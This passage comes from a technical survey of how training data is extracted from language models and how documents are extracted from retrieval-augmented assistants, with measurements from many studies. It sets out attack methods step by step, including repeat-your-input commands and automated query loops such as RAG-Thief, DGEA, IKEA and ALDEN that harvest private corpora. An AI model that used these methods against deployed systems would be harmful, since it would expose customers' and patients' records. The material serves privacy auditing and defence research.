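| Probability a passage must exceed at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, less the 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate was about 24% of the match rate for training passages. Predictability alone would therefore produce roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions, but the comparison can't show which ones. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced far fewer passages, but almost none of the matches were due to chance or predictability. The only unseen passage it reproduced contained text from before the cutoff.

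The last two rows of the table use the probability of each continuation instead of greedy decoding. Many 10-token continuations are easy to guess, so the model has to be almost certain of one before the result counts as evidence of memorisation. Few unseen texts have a 50-token continuation with even a tiny probability, so a much lower probability is enough at that length, and more training passages meet the threshold. Cooper and colleagues criticise several studies that counted short matches, in one case runs of five words, without testing unseen texts.

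A few bad controls can greatly change the measured rate of memorisation. A manual check found older text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. At the strictest setting, removing those 12 raised the share of training passages that showed memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06%.

To measure how much of a particular book a model had memorised, the researchers paired four books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, and scored every overlapping 50-token stretch of each. They set the threshold at the highest score in the later book after removing its quotations from older works. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".

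The thresholds ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. Even the lowest corresponds to an average probability of about 0.29 per token over a 50-token passage. In the control for *The Hunger Games*, no passage of the author's new prose had a probability above $10^{-27}$. By this standard, the model had memorised more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of a book of essays, *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). It had memorised practically nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller, although that book was in the training data too.

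The book results have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because overlapping stretches of a single book are not independent samples. Each threshold depends on the most predictable passage in one control book. However, the main finding doesn't depend on the exact threshold. When the researchers raised the thresholds 100,000-fold, the three shares fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

### Memorised but out of reach

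An attacker would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to have a 95% chance of extracting a passage that the model produces with probability $10^{-21}$. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorised only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker can obtain it within a realistic number of queries.

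With 100,000 attempts, for example, a passage must have a probability of about 0.00003, or an average of roughly 0.81 per token. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met this standard word for word, and 18.7% did if up to five tokens could differ. More than half of the book was therefore memorised but out of reach of repeated sampling. A systematic search through likely continuations can recover some of these passages with about as much computation as 20 attempts, so the definition also allows for methods other than sampling.

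The gap matters because people ask about memorisation for different reasons. A privacy officer may care mainly about what an attacker can obtain, but someone who wants to know what the parameters contain would also count passages that nobody could sample.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the result of a calculation. A training method $T$ has this property if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

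$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[T(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this guarantee by capping each record's effect on every training step and adding random noise. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, an attacker who starts from even odds can correctly guess whether a record was in the data at most 73% of the time.

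The guarantee also limits how much training on a record can help someone reconstruct it. Suppose an attacker without access to the model would guess the record with probability $p_0$. With access, the probability of success is at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/p_0} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ again, the limit is less than three in a billion for a random account number with $p_0$ of one in a billion, and 64% for a much-quoted sentence with $p_0 = 0.4$. Differential privacy therefore protects secrets that are hard to guess but does little to stop a model from producing text that is easy to guess. The protection also weakens when the same text occurs in many records, because the limit applies to each record separately.

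*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that this makes differential privacy a poor measure of extraction risk through an API. Differential privacy limits how much training can raise a text's probability, but an attacker's chance of extracting the text depends on how high that probability is. A text can also be detectable as training data while being safe from extraction. If training raises its probability from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-6}$, a membership test might detect the change, but an attacker would still need about a million attempts to obtain the text.

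Liu, Evans and Xiong's formal argument compares upper limits, so it shows what the guarantee fails to rule out, but not how often such leaks happen. It also uses a broader notion of extraction than the matched comparison does. Cooper and colleagues would not treat the output of an easily guessed sentence as evidence of memorisation, but Liu, Evans and Xiong would still count it as a leak if the sentence belongs to a text that someone wants to protect, such as a copyrighted book.

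### Measuring extraction risk through an API

Liu, Evans and Xiong propose calling an API $(l, b)$-inextractable if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ queries on average to obtain any protected string of $l$ tokens. They estimate $b$ for an attacker who already knows the text and can adjust the API's sampling settings for every token. If the correct token is the $r$-th most probable, this attacker can restrict the choice to the top $r$ tokens and make them almost equally likely, which brings the chance of the correct one close to $1/r$. The chance can't exceed $1/r$, because the other tokens in that group are all at least as probable. They multiply these upper limits to get the estimate for the whole string.

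In the Pythia example above, one token ranked second and all the others first, so this attacker would need about two attempts on average instead of six. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because a real attacker couldn't choose the settings so well without knowing the text. It also depends on what the API lets users control, and Liu, Evans and Xiong list GPT-5 as offering no control over sampling.

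Differential privacy reduced extraction from GPT-2 fine-tuned on the Enron emails, but choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ added little, especially for 10-token strings. Training Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions and avoid verbatim reproduction had a larger effect. It reduced the share of tested book passages that were extractable within $2^{32}$ (about four billion) queries from about 20% to 0.4%, and API limits reduced it further to 0.03%.

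Membership inference is also a poor substitute for measuring extraction directly. In one study, its results tracked extraction risk fairly well when the attack used only the model's raw confidence in a text, but less well when the attack corrected for how predictable the text was, as the study's most accurate attack did. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have too much training data for reliable membership inference on an average text. An auditor therefore can't conclude from failed membership inference that no text is extractable.

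### The objection that models complete text they never saw

Some researchers doubt that reproducing a text is good evidence that a model was trained on it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token texts that the models could complete exactly from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these texts from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the texts.

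The researchers found several explanations. Some texts had near-duplicates in the data, some had survived in shorter fragments, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small OLMo model. Many of the texts that model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different copies.

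Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also fine-tuned models to complete six chosen texts, using datasets built to share no sequence of a given length with those texts. One method was to include many shorter pieces of the target text. A developer could therefore release a model that reproduces a text and truthfully say that, by a common definition, the text was absent from the training data.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate counts as training data because the model was trained on its content. They argue that a model that completes such a text has memorised it, so the example doesn't undermine extraction as evidence of memorisation. They add that results from one procedure can't discredit a properly calibrated result from another. They make the same reply to Morris and colleagues, whom they also count among the critics.

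The fall from 40% to 1% supports this reply, and Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues themselves describe many of the remaining texts as members of the training data under a different definition. A narrower but important objection remains, because a calibrated match is good evidence that a passage's content reached the model during training but can't show which copy the model learned from. A publisher who finds a paragraph of a novel in a model's output still doesn't know whether the developer trained on the book, on a review that quoted it, or on scattered excerpts.

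### Why retrieved passages need different evidence

Suppose the electronics retailer's support assistant outputs an old customer ticket word for word because the retriever put the ticket into the model's input and the model copied it, much as OLMo repeated the Wikipedia texts. If researchers added newly written tickets to the index as controls, the model could copy those just as easily. A matched comparison would show no sign of memorisation, but a stranger would still have read the customer's details.

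To prove this kind of leak, an investigator has to show that the ticket was in the retrieval corpus, that the attacker's own message didn't contain it, and that the retailer's policy didn't allow its release. The ticket's predictability matters only if the attacker might have guessed it. Training the generator with differential privacy wouldn't have helped, because the ticket was never in its training data. To protect the ticket, differential privacy would have to cover retrieval or answer generation, which is how researchers have adapted it to RAG systems.

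## Controlled experiments: training data from open models

Most of what researchers know about memorisation comes from open models. Several companies publish their models' parameters, so anyone can run the models and read the probability they give to every token. A few groups also publish the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) built a searchable index of about 6 trillion training tokens for OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters, to check whether passages the model wrote were in its training data. Building the index took at least 60,000 processor hours. Researchers can also train their own models and change one condition at a time, such as the number of parameters or the number of copies of a text.

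Open models lack the filters and refusals that commercial services add. Experiments on them therefore measure how much training data can be extracted from the model itself, and the rates don't carry over to a chat service that may decline a request or block an answer. Many of the models are also base models, which only continue a text and haven't been further trained to act as assistants.

### Size, repetition and context

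In 2022, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* identified three conditions that increase extraction. The researchers used GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile. They drew about 500,000 passages from it, deliberately including many that recur hundreds of times. They measured discoverable extraction of the last 50 tokens of each passage, using the rest of the passage as the prompt.

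Each tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extracted passages by 19 percentage points. The share also rose with the number of copies in the training data and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. To check that larger models weren't simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had different training data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

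These percentages are high because the sample contained many duplicates. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that at least 1% of the Pile was extractable from the largest model.

The amount of memorised text differed greatly between model families. The 66-billion-parameter version of Meta's OPT memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and used a somewhat different mix of texts, and the researchers couldn't tell which of these explained the gap. Size is therefore a good guide to memorisation only when comparing models from the same family.

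The effect of repetition was less regular. Google's T5 models reproduced passages with about 140 copies in the training data more often than passages with 160 to 196 copies, because many of the 140-copy passages were mostly blank space. Text that recurs often on the web may also be unusually simple, so a study of existing training data can't easily separate the effect of repetition from that of simplicity.

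*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, randomly choosing whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Some of the models trained on 100 billion tokens and others on 500 billion. Memorisation depended on a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus, not just on its number of copies. Models memorised a password better when it occurred once in the smaller corpus than when it occurred once in the larger one. Wei and colleagues also planted texts at different stages of training in six further models, and found that a model can forget a text that occurs only early in training. Their larger corpus is a thirtieth of the size of Llama 3's.

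Developers have begun to plant such texts in the training data of general-purpose models. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers added passages from public-domain books, with 1 to 128 copies of each, so that researchers could measure memorisation. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) confirms the effect of size for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The models also recalled repeated excerpts much better near the beginning than elsewhere, so an experiment that tests only openings can overstate how much of a document is at risk.

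### Attackers who combine prompts and models

A typical experiment tries one prompt on one model, but an attacker can try many prompts on many models. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) measured the difference this makes, using 100,000 passages from the training data of the open Pythia models. The experiment used five of the model sizes that Pythia's developers published, along with checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. A passage counted as extracted if any combination of prompt, size and checkpoint produced it.

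Some passages could be extracted only with a shorter prompt, a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint, although each of these usually extracts less. Using many checkpoints instead of one raised the extraction rate more than 1.5-fold. Combining two kinds of variation, such as prompt length and checkpoint, gave two to three times the rate of the basic attack. An attacker on a limited budget could extract more with several cheap attacks than with one attack on the largest model.

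In a separate test, the researchers prompted the models with the text that came just before each of 2,000 personal details in the Pile. The best single model produced 22% of the details within 100 tokens. Combining the model sizes raised this to 31%, and combining checkpoints raised it to 33%.

An attacker who collects many different answers still has to work out which one is genuine. More and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the original text and wants to check whether the model memorised it. That assumption fits an author or an auditor better than a thief. The Pythia models were also trained on the same data in the same order, which may not be true of successive versions of a commercial model. Still, an auditor who tests a single model with a single prompt is likely to miss much of what could be extracted from the whole family.

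### Books in open-weight models

Average rates hide large differences between texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models to measure how much of each of 200 books they had memorised. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers had used for training. The researchers picked half of the sample at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

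They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This standard is much stricter than the calibrated thresholds described earlier, so the results are minimum figures. In a control novel published after the Llama models were trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations met the standard.

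Most models had memorised very little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, even though only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages were extractable from it. The table shows the share of two books that three models would reproduce with a probability of at least 1% per attempt. All three had Books3 in their training data. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

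| Model | First Harry Potter novel | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are similar in size, so size can't explain why the newer one memorised so much more of Harry Potter. Differences between companies' models were just as large. Llama 3.1 70B memorised 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67B model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't disclosed whether they used Books3, so part of this gap may come from the training data. But Cooper and colleagues also found wide gaps for books that all the developers had almost certainly used.

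Longer prompts extracted more text here too. Extractable coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For other books, coverage levelled off well before the whole text became extractable.

These tests require a copy of the book, since the prompts come from it. To test whether someone without a copy could extract the book, Cooper and colleagues started Llama 3.1 70B with only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel. They searched for the most probable continuation, fed the output back to the model and supplied the chapter headings as they went. This produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. It also depended on control over how the model chose its tokens,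 though researchers have since extracted long book passages from commercial services.

### Data used for fine-tuning and later training

Companies have more reason to worry about the private records they use for fine-tuning, such as the electronics retailer's old support tickets. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that carry out tasks such as making bookings. During a conversation, the bot keeps a structured record of what the customer wants, which might include a restaurant's name, the time, the number of guests and a phone number. It is trained to write these records but not to reproduce the customer's words, so the researchers tried to extract the records.

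They had the bot write records without giving it a conversation and restricted its choices to categories that the service handles. They then ranked the results by how strongly the model's probabilities suggested they were training data, with a correction for generic phrases. Among the 100 highest-ranked results, up to 67% of individual values and 26% of complete records matched the training data. When the attacker already knew part of a record, these figures rose to 100% and over 70%.

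The figures are best cases, and they measure the share of the attacker's top guesses that were right, not the share of customers whose records leaked. Matches on single values are weak evidence of harm, because a type of food or a common booking time doesn't identify anyone. Complete records are a better measure, and Zhang and colleagues recovered many. But the attack needs the model's probabilities and direct access to the part of the output that holds the record. A bot that returns only its final reply would be much harder to attack this way.

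The training format made the problem worse because each turn of a conversation repeats the record from earlier turns, so the dataset contains many near-copies of the same details. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on whole conversations instead, and having the bot copy values from the current conversation.

*TRAP* (2026) scores only the sensitive part of each fine-tuning text, such as the diagnosis in a medical case, because a measure of the whole document can miss that detail. It uses the score for membership inference, so a high score doesn't mean that an attacker could recover the diagnosis.

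#### The developer's own training examples

Model developers also have private data to protect. After the main training on general text, they use carefully chosen questions and answers to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that open models readily produce close versions of these examples. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the formatting marker that opens a user's turn, which developers usually introduce at this later stage of training. The model then wrote both a question and an answer.

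Comparing the wording of 100,000 such outputs with the real examples suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing. The researchers then generated a million outputs and compared embeddings, which capture similarity of meaning. This revealed at least ten times as much memorisation. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem and its solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options. The text-matching score was 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embedding score was 0.99.

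Similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation than identical wording, because a model that has learned a type of exercise can also write new ones, and Barbero and colleagues chose their similarity threshold by hand. But a competitor may not care whether an example is an exact copy. Barbero and colleagues trained another model on the extracted examples and recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. Copying behaviour may therefore overlap with stealing data, since a company that distils a rival's model may be training partly on the rival's own examples. The attack doesn't directly apply to closed services, where users normally can't control the formatting markers.

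#### Code that works the same way

Program code can also leak without matching the original text, because two programs can do the same thing with different variable names and structure. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of leak in four open models and five programming languages. The researchers selected public functions containing logic that an owner might want to protect, and gave each model a function's opening line and the code before it. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results.

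To rule out ordinary programming skill as the explanation, the researchers ran the same test on a closely related model, usually an earlier checkpoint, that had not trained on that dataset. They counted a function as memorised only if the later model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs and the earlier model's version did not. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this standard even though the later model's version differed substantially in wording from the original. Text comparison missed over 90% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged.

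The comparison with the earlier model makes this stronger evidence than similarity alone, although some of the code was also in that model's training data. The rate was 20% to 70% higher in OLMo 3's 32-billion-parameter version than in its 7-billion-parameter version, so the effect of model size also holds for code that no text search would find.

All these experiments assume that no one has tampered with training. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who does so can make a model memorise secrets the attacker has never seen.

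### How often models leak without an attack

An attack measures what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract training text, but a company may also want to know how often ordinary use produces such text. Barmina and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary use in OLMo 3 and two smaller models, one trained mostly on English and the other a version of that model trained further on mainly Danish text. They collected 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the training data for matching runs of at least 50 tokens. The ranges below cover the three models and their training collections.

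| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence close to the training data in subject and style | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The researchers removed any sentence that occurred in the training data, so simple copying doesn't raise the rates in the first two rows. Ordinary sentences produced far fewer long matches than an attack, but repeated generation still increased the risk. When the researchers generated ten outputs for each ordinary sentence, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one long match.

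The results without a prompt were less expected. OLMo 3 accounts for the 41.4%, and most of the long matches the researchers inspected were coding exercises and other code. The lowest figure comes from searching for English training text in the Danish model's mostly Danish output. Across the models, much of the reproduced text was boilerplate such as licences and templates, which usually does little harm. But boilerplate can't explain the whole result, because in two of the four comparisons, even matches that occurred only once in the training data were at least as common without a prompt as under attack. For the English model, the figures were 6.6% without a prompt and 5.1% under attack.

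These prompts aren't a sample of what customers type, since they leave out, for example, requests that name a book or an author. All three models are base models, and Barmina and colleagues warn that training a model to be an assistant could make it more or less likely to leak. The low rate for everyday sentences is therefore encouraging, but it isn't an estimate of the rate for a commercial assistant.

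### What remedies achieve and what they cost

Removing duplicates from the training data is the most established remedy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web data with and without exact duplicates. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, deduplication cut the extraction rate from 3.6% to 1.2%. It didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies, probably because the software missed some near-duplicates. Deduplication also reduced extraction in experiments by More and colleagues, but combining prompts and checkpoints still extracted much more than a single attack.

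Duplicates that share a meaning but not the same text are harder to remove. Meeus and colleagues found that functional memorisation was associated with many similar versions of the same code, and suggested filtering by meaning as well. Developers have to do all this before training, so it doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

Wei and colleagues propose diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Dilution requires more data and computing power, and a model doesn't fully forget old material that stays in the training mix. When the developers of the Danish model continued its training, they drew a third of the mix from the original English collection. The rate at which attacks produced long matches with that collection fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%. Neither remedy suits a retailer that fine-tunes on its tickets, because the tickets come last and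 make up most of the fine-tuning data.

Training with differential privacy offers a formal guarantee, but stronger protection makes the model less useful. Al Mamun and colleagues found that it stopped even their tampered models from writing out the secrets. A different attack still identified the secrets by comparing how well the model predicted candidate texts and slight variations of them. Adding enough noise to suppress this attack made the model significantly less useful. The attack needs the model's scores for texts that the attacker chooses, so it wouldn't work directly against a service that returns only generated text.

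El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026), in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*, added a component just before the last layer of a finished model and trained only that component. It compresses the hidden vectors so that less of the exact wording gets through. In Llama 3.1 8B, the number of extractable passages fell from 1,506 to 106 for *Animal Farm*, but only from 1,432 to 957 for *Crime and Punishment*.

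An ordinary extra layer without the compression also reduced the *Animal Farm* figure, to 502, so part of the benefit came from disturbing the model. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0 to 59.8, and it generated text about 10% more slowly. A second model, Qwen3 8B, lost almost nothing on the same test. The parameters still encode the memorised texts, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the extra component. The method is therefore better suited to a company that keeps its model behind an API than to one that publishes it.

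## Controlled experiments: documents from a retrieval corpus

Extracting documents from a retrieval corpus doesn't depend on what the model has memorised. The main difficulty is reaching enough of the corpus, because each answer can reveal only the few passages the retriever fetched for that question. An attacker who wants a large part of it has to ask many questions that each retrieve new passages.

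Researchers measure how well these attacks work on retrieval systems they build themselves. They fill a database with documents, connect it to a language model, run an attack and compare each answer with the passages retrieved for it. Access to those passages, which an outsider lacks, lets them tell whether an attack failed because it retrieved too few or because the model didn't repeat them.

### The two conditions for a leak

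An attacker tries to cause a leak with every question, but leaks can also happen by accident. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that includes details of an identifiable patient when it answers a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacker's message into information and a command. The information, which changes from one message to the next, steers the retriever towards certain passages, as a question about cracked screens would. The command, which usually stays the same, is an instruction to reproduce the text the generator has received.

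Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the effect of the two parts separately, using six published attacks. Reach is the number of different passages the questions fetched, as a share of the most they could have fetched. Compliance is the share of questions for which the model repeated at least one fetched passage. The amount that leaked was close to the product of the two:

$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{reach} \times \text{compliance}$$

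One attack, from Zeng and colleagues' 2024 study, had a reach of between 83% and 87% on a corpus of Enron emails, whichever model wrote the answers. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash repeated passages for 88.5% of the questions and leaked 72.3% of the possible passages, while Alibaba's Qwen3 235B repeated passages for only 0.5% of the questions and leaked almost nothing.

A model that complies usually repeats whole passages. In one test of OpenAI's o4-mini on scientific abstracts, Zhang and colleagues counted a passage as leaked if an answer contained at least about 30% of its text. By that measure, 52.1% of the possible passages leaked, compared with 52.0% when they raised the threshold to 90%.

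### How one answer leads to the next question

Suppose an attacker asks the electronics retailer's assistant about cracked screens and adds a command to repeat its input. The answer contains a warranty paragraph and an old support ticket whose author also mentions a battery recall. The attacker's program saves both passages and uses the ticket to write a question about the recall. That question retrieves more tickets, one of which names a repair centre, and the program asks about the centre next. The attacker needs little knowledge of the corpus at the start because the answers reveal what it covers.

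The attacker usually has a second language model write the questions, so the loop can run unattended. The program also has to recognise which parts of an answer come from the corpus. Earlier attacks often fail at this when a model mixes retrieved text with knowledge from its training, according to *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

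The loop can also keep returning the same text, because a question based on a leaked passage tends to retrieve that passage again. The main attacks differ mostly in how they avoid this repetition.

### Efficiency and coverage

Studies report an attack's success as efficiency or coverage, which are easy to confuse. Efficiency is the number of distinct documents the attack obtained divided by the total number of passages retrieved (the number of questions times the passages per question). Coverage is the number of distinct documents obtained divided by the number of documents in the corpus.

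For example, an attacker might ask 100 questions of a system that holds 1,000 documents and returns three passages per question, or 300 passages in total. If those passages come from 150 distinct documents, the efficiency is 150/300, or 50%, and the coverage is 150/1,000, or 15%. If the attacker has found 750 documents after 1,000 questions, coverage has risen to 75% but efficiency has fallen to 750/3,000, or 25%, because most of the later passages come from documents the attacker had already found.

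Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave one attack a large budget. The attack covered 30.4% of a corpus after 500 questions, 47.0% after 1,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last thousand questions added only 1.5 percentage points.

An attack can be very efficient and still extract only a tiny fraction of a large corpus. The best result in *LeakDojo* was 88.3% leakage on the Enron emails with 200 questions. The retriever returned five passages per question, so the attack obtained about 880 of the 577,401 emails, or 0.15%. Even an attacker who never received the same email twice would need more than 115,000 questions to collect them all.

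### How the main attacks search a corpus

#### Fixed questions and feedback

In Zeng and colleagues' attack, the attacker prepares all the questions in advance, without using earlier answers to choose later ones. Each question combines text on some subject with a command. This can work for someone who wants a particular kind of record, but the questions often retrieve the same passages. *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on a corpus of medical dialogues with 250 questions, each retrieving three passages. When Llama 2 7B wrote the answers, the attack obtained only 103 distinct passages out of a possible 750.

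Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Thief*, automated the loop. Their program keeps one list of everything it has extracted and another of passages it hasn't yet used. It takes a passage from the second list, has a language model guess the surrounding text, and turns the guesses into new questions. This should work best when the operator has cut long documents into overlapping pieces, because the text before and after a passage is then in the corpus too. The benefit is less clear for a collection of unrelated tickets.

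Jiang and colleagues report that their attack, RAG-Thief, extracted over 70% of the passages in retrieval systems they had set up, some on their own computers and others on two commercial platforms, OpenAI's GPTs and ByteDance's Coze. The corpora contained only public data. A revised version of the paper calls the attack CopyBreak.

*Pirates of the RAG* (2024) describes a similar loop that explores the corpus through keywords and is meant to cover all of it. The attacker needs to run only an openly available language model and embedding model.

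#### Searching by embedding

The dynamic greedy embedding attack (DGEA), which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in 2024, chooses queries by their embeddings instead of their subjects. It picks a target embedding as far as possible from those of all the passages it has extracted. It then starts from a placeholder text and replaces tokens, keeping the changes that bring the text's embedding closer to the target. The resulting query is usually gibberish, but a basic retriever still returns the passages nearest to it.

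The attacker needs an embedding model for this calculation. If the retriever uses a different one, a text that is far from the extracted passages in the attacker's embedding space may be close to them in the retriever's.

#### Ordinary questions

The implicit knowledge extraction attack, or IKEA, uses no command at all. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, designed it to look like normal use and to collect the information in the answers instead of the exact wording. The program starts from the subject of the corpus, such as medicine:

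1. A language model proposes concepts related to the subject, and the program keeps those that differ enough from one another.
2. The program picks a concept, asks an ordinary question about it and saves the answer.
3. If the assistant declines to answer or the answer is off the subject, the program becomes less likely to choose similar concepts later.
4. If the answer is useful, the program looks for a new concept that is still related to the answer but as different as possible from the question. It repeats this step until the answers become repetitive, then returns to step 2.

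Step 4 is a small optimisation problem. With $q$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $s$ for the similarity of two embeddings, the new concept is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{w} \; s(w, q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(w, y) \ge \gamma \, s(q, y)$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits how far the program can move from the last answer. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.5. A higher value made the attack more efficient but increased token use.

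In tests with 256 questions and no defences, IKEA's efficiency was 87% on a corpus of 112,000 medical dialogues, compared with 41% for DGEA and 29% for RAG-Thief. The paper's introduction gives the result as "over 91% of text chunks". That figure matches the highest efficiency in its main set of tests, but the share of the corpus extracted was much lower. The system passed four passages per question to the model, so the attack could have reached at most 1,024 documents, or less than 1% of the medical corpus. On a corpus of 1,270 Pokémon descriptions, an efficiency of 61% meant that the attack extracted about half of the documents.

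Wang and colleagues also count a document as extracted whenever the retriever fetched it and the assistant gave a real answer, even if the answer used little of the document. On a scale from 0 to 1, IKEA's answers had a word overlap of 0.28 with the best-matching medical dialogue, compared with 0.96 for DGEA's.

Some of the overlap comes from the model's general knowledge. When the researchers asked the model the same medical questions without the corpus, the answers' similarity in meaning to the documents fell from 0.71 to 0.58, and the word overlap fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The corpus clearly contributed something, but an attacker could have learned part of the material from any good model. The extra information can still be worth taking. A copy of the system built from the answers IKEA collected diagnosed illnesses from symptoms with an accuracy of 0.38, compared with 0.41 for the original.

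#### Estimating what the corpus contains

ALDEN combines ordinary-looking questions with a command. Lyu and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who knew each topic's share of the corpus could divide questions among topics accordingly. Their program extracts keywords from each answer, groups similar ones and uses the size of each group to estimate that topic's share. Topics it has already asked about would dominate this estimate, so the program gradually reduces their weight. It then drafts several questions on widely separated topics. It scores each draft by multiplying the estimated weight of its topics by how little they overlap with those of any earlier question.

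On the medical dialogues, ALDEN obtained 574 distinct passages out of a possible 750 with Llama 2 7B, and 636 with GPT-4. The next best attack, from *Pirates of the RAG*, obtained 445 and 486. Without the topic estimate, ALDEN obtained 450 with Llama 2 7B. Giving ALDEN the true distribution of topics instead of an estimate improved the results only slightly, so better estimates are unlikely to help much.

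Lyu and colleagues also counted personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, which measures harm better than counting passages. With Llama 2 7B, 62% of ALDEN's questions to the medical system produced an answer containing at least one such detail, compared with 13% or less for the other attacks. Writing all 250 questions with a small commercial model cost about two cents.

### The KDD 2026 benchmark

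Studies of individual attacks use different corpora, models and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues therefore tested six ways of choosing questions under the same conditions. They presented the benchmark at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026.

The four main corpora contain 112,000 medical conversations (HealthCareMagic), 517,000 Enron emails, 26,000 entries about the Harry Potter books, and 1,300 entries about Pokémon. The benchmark has separate measures for the stages of an attack. Retrieval effectiveness is the share of all fetched passages that were distinct and relevant to the attacker's goal. Generation effectiveness is how closely the answers match the fetched passages in wording or meaning. A combined measure counts only passages that the retriever fetched and the generator also reproduced. The success rate is the share of questions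 for which the retriever fetched at least one relevant passage and the generator gave an informative answer.

The table gives retrieval effectiveness without defences, averaged over the four corpora. In the last column, the program also had to make each new question different from its earlier ones.

| How the attack chooses questions | Original | With more varied questions |
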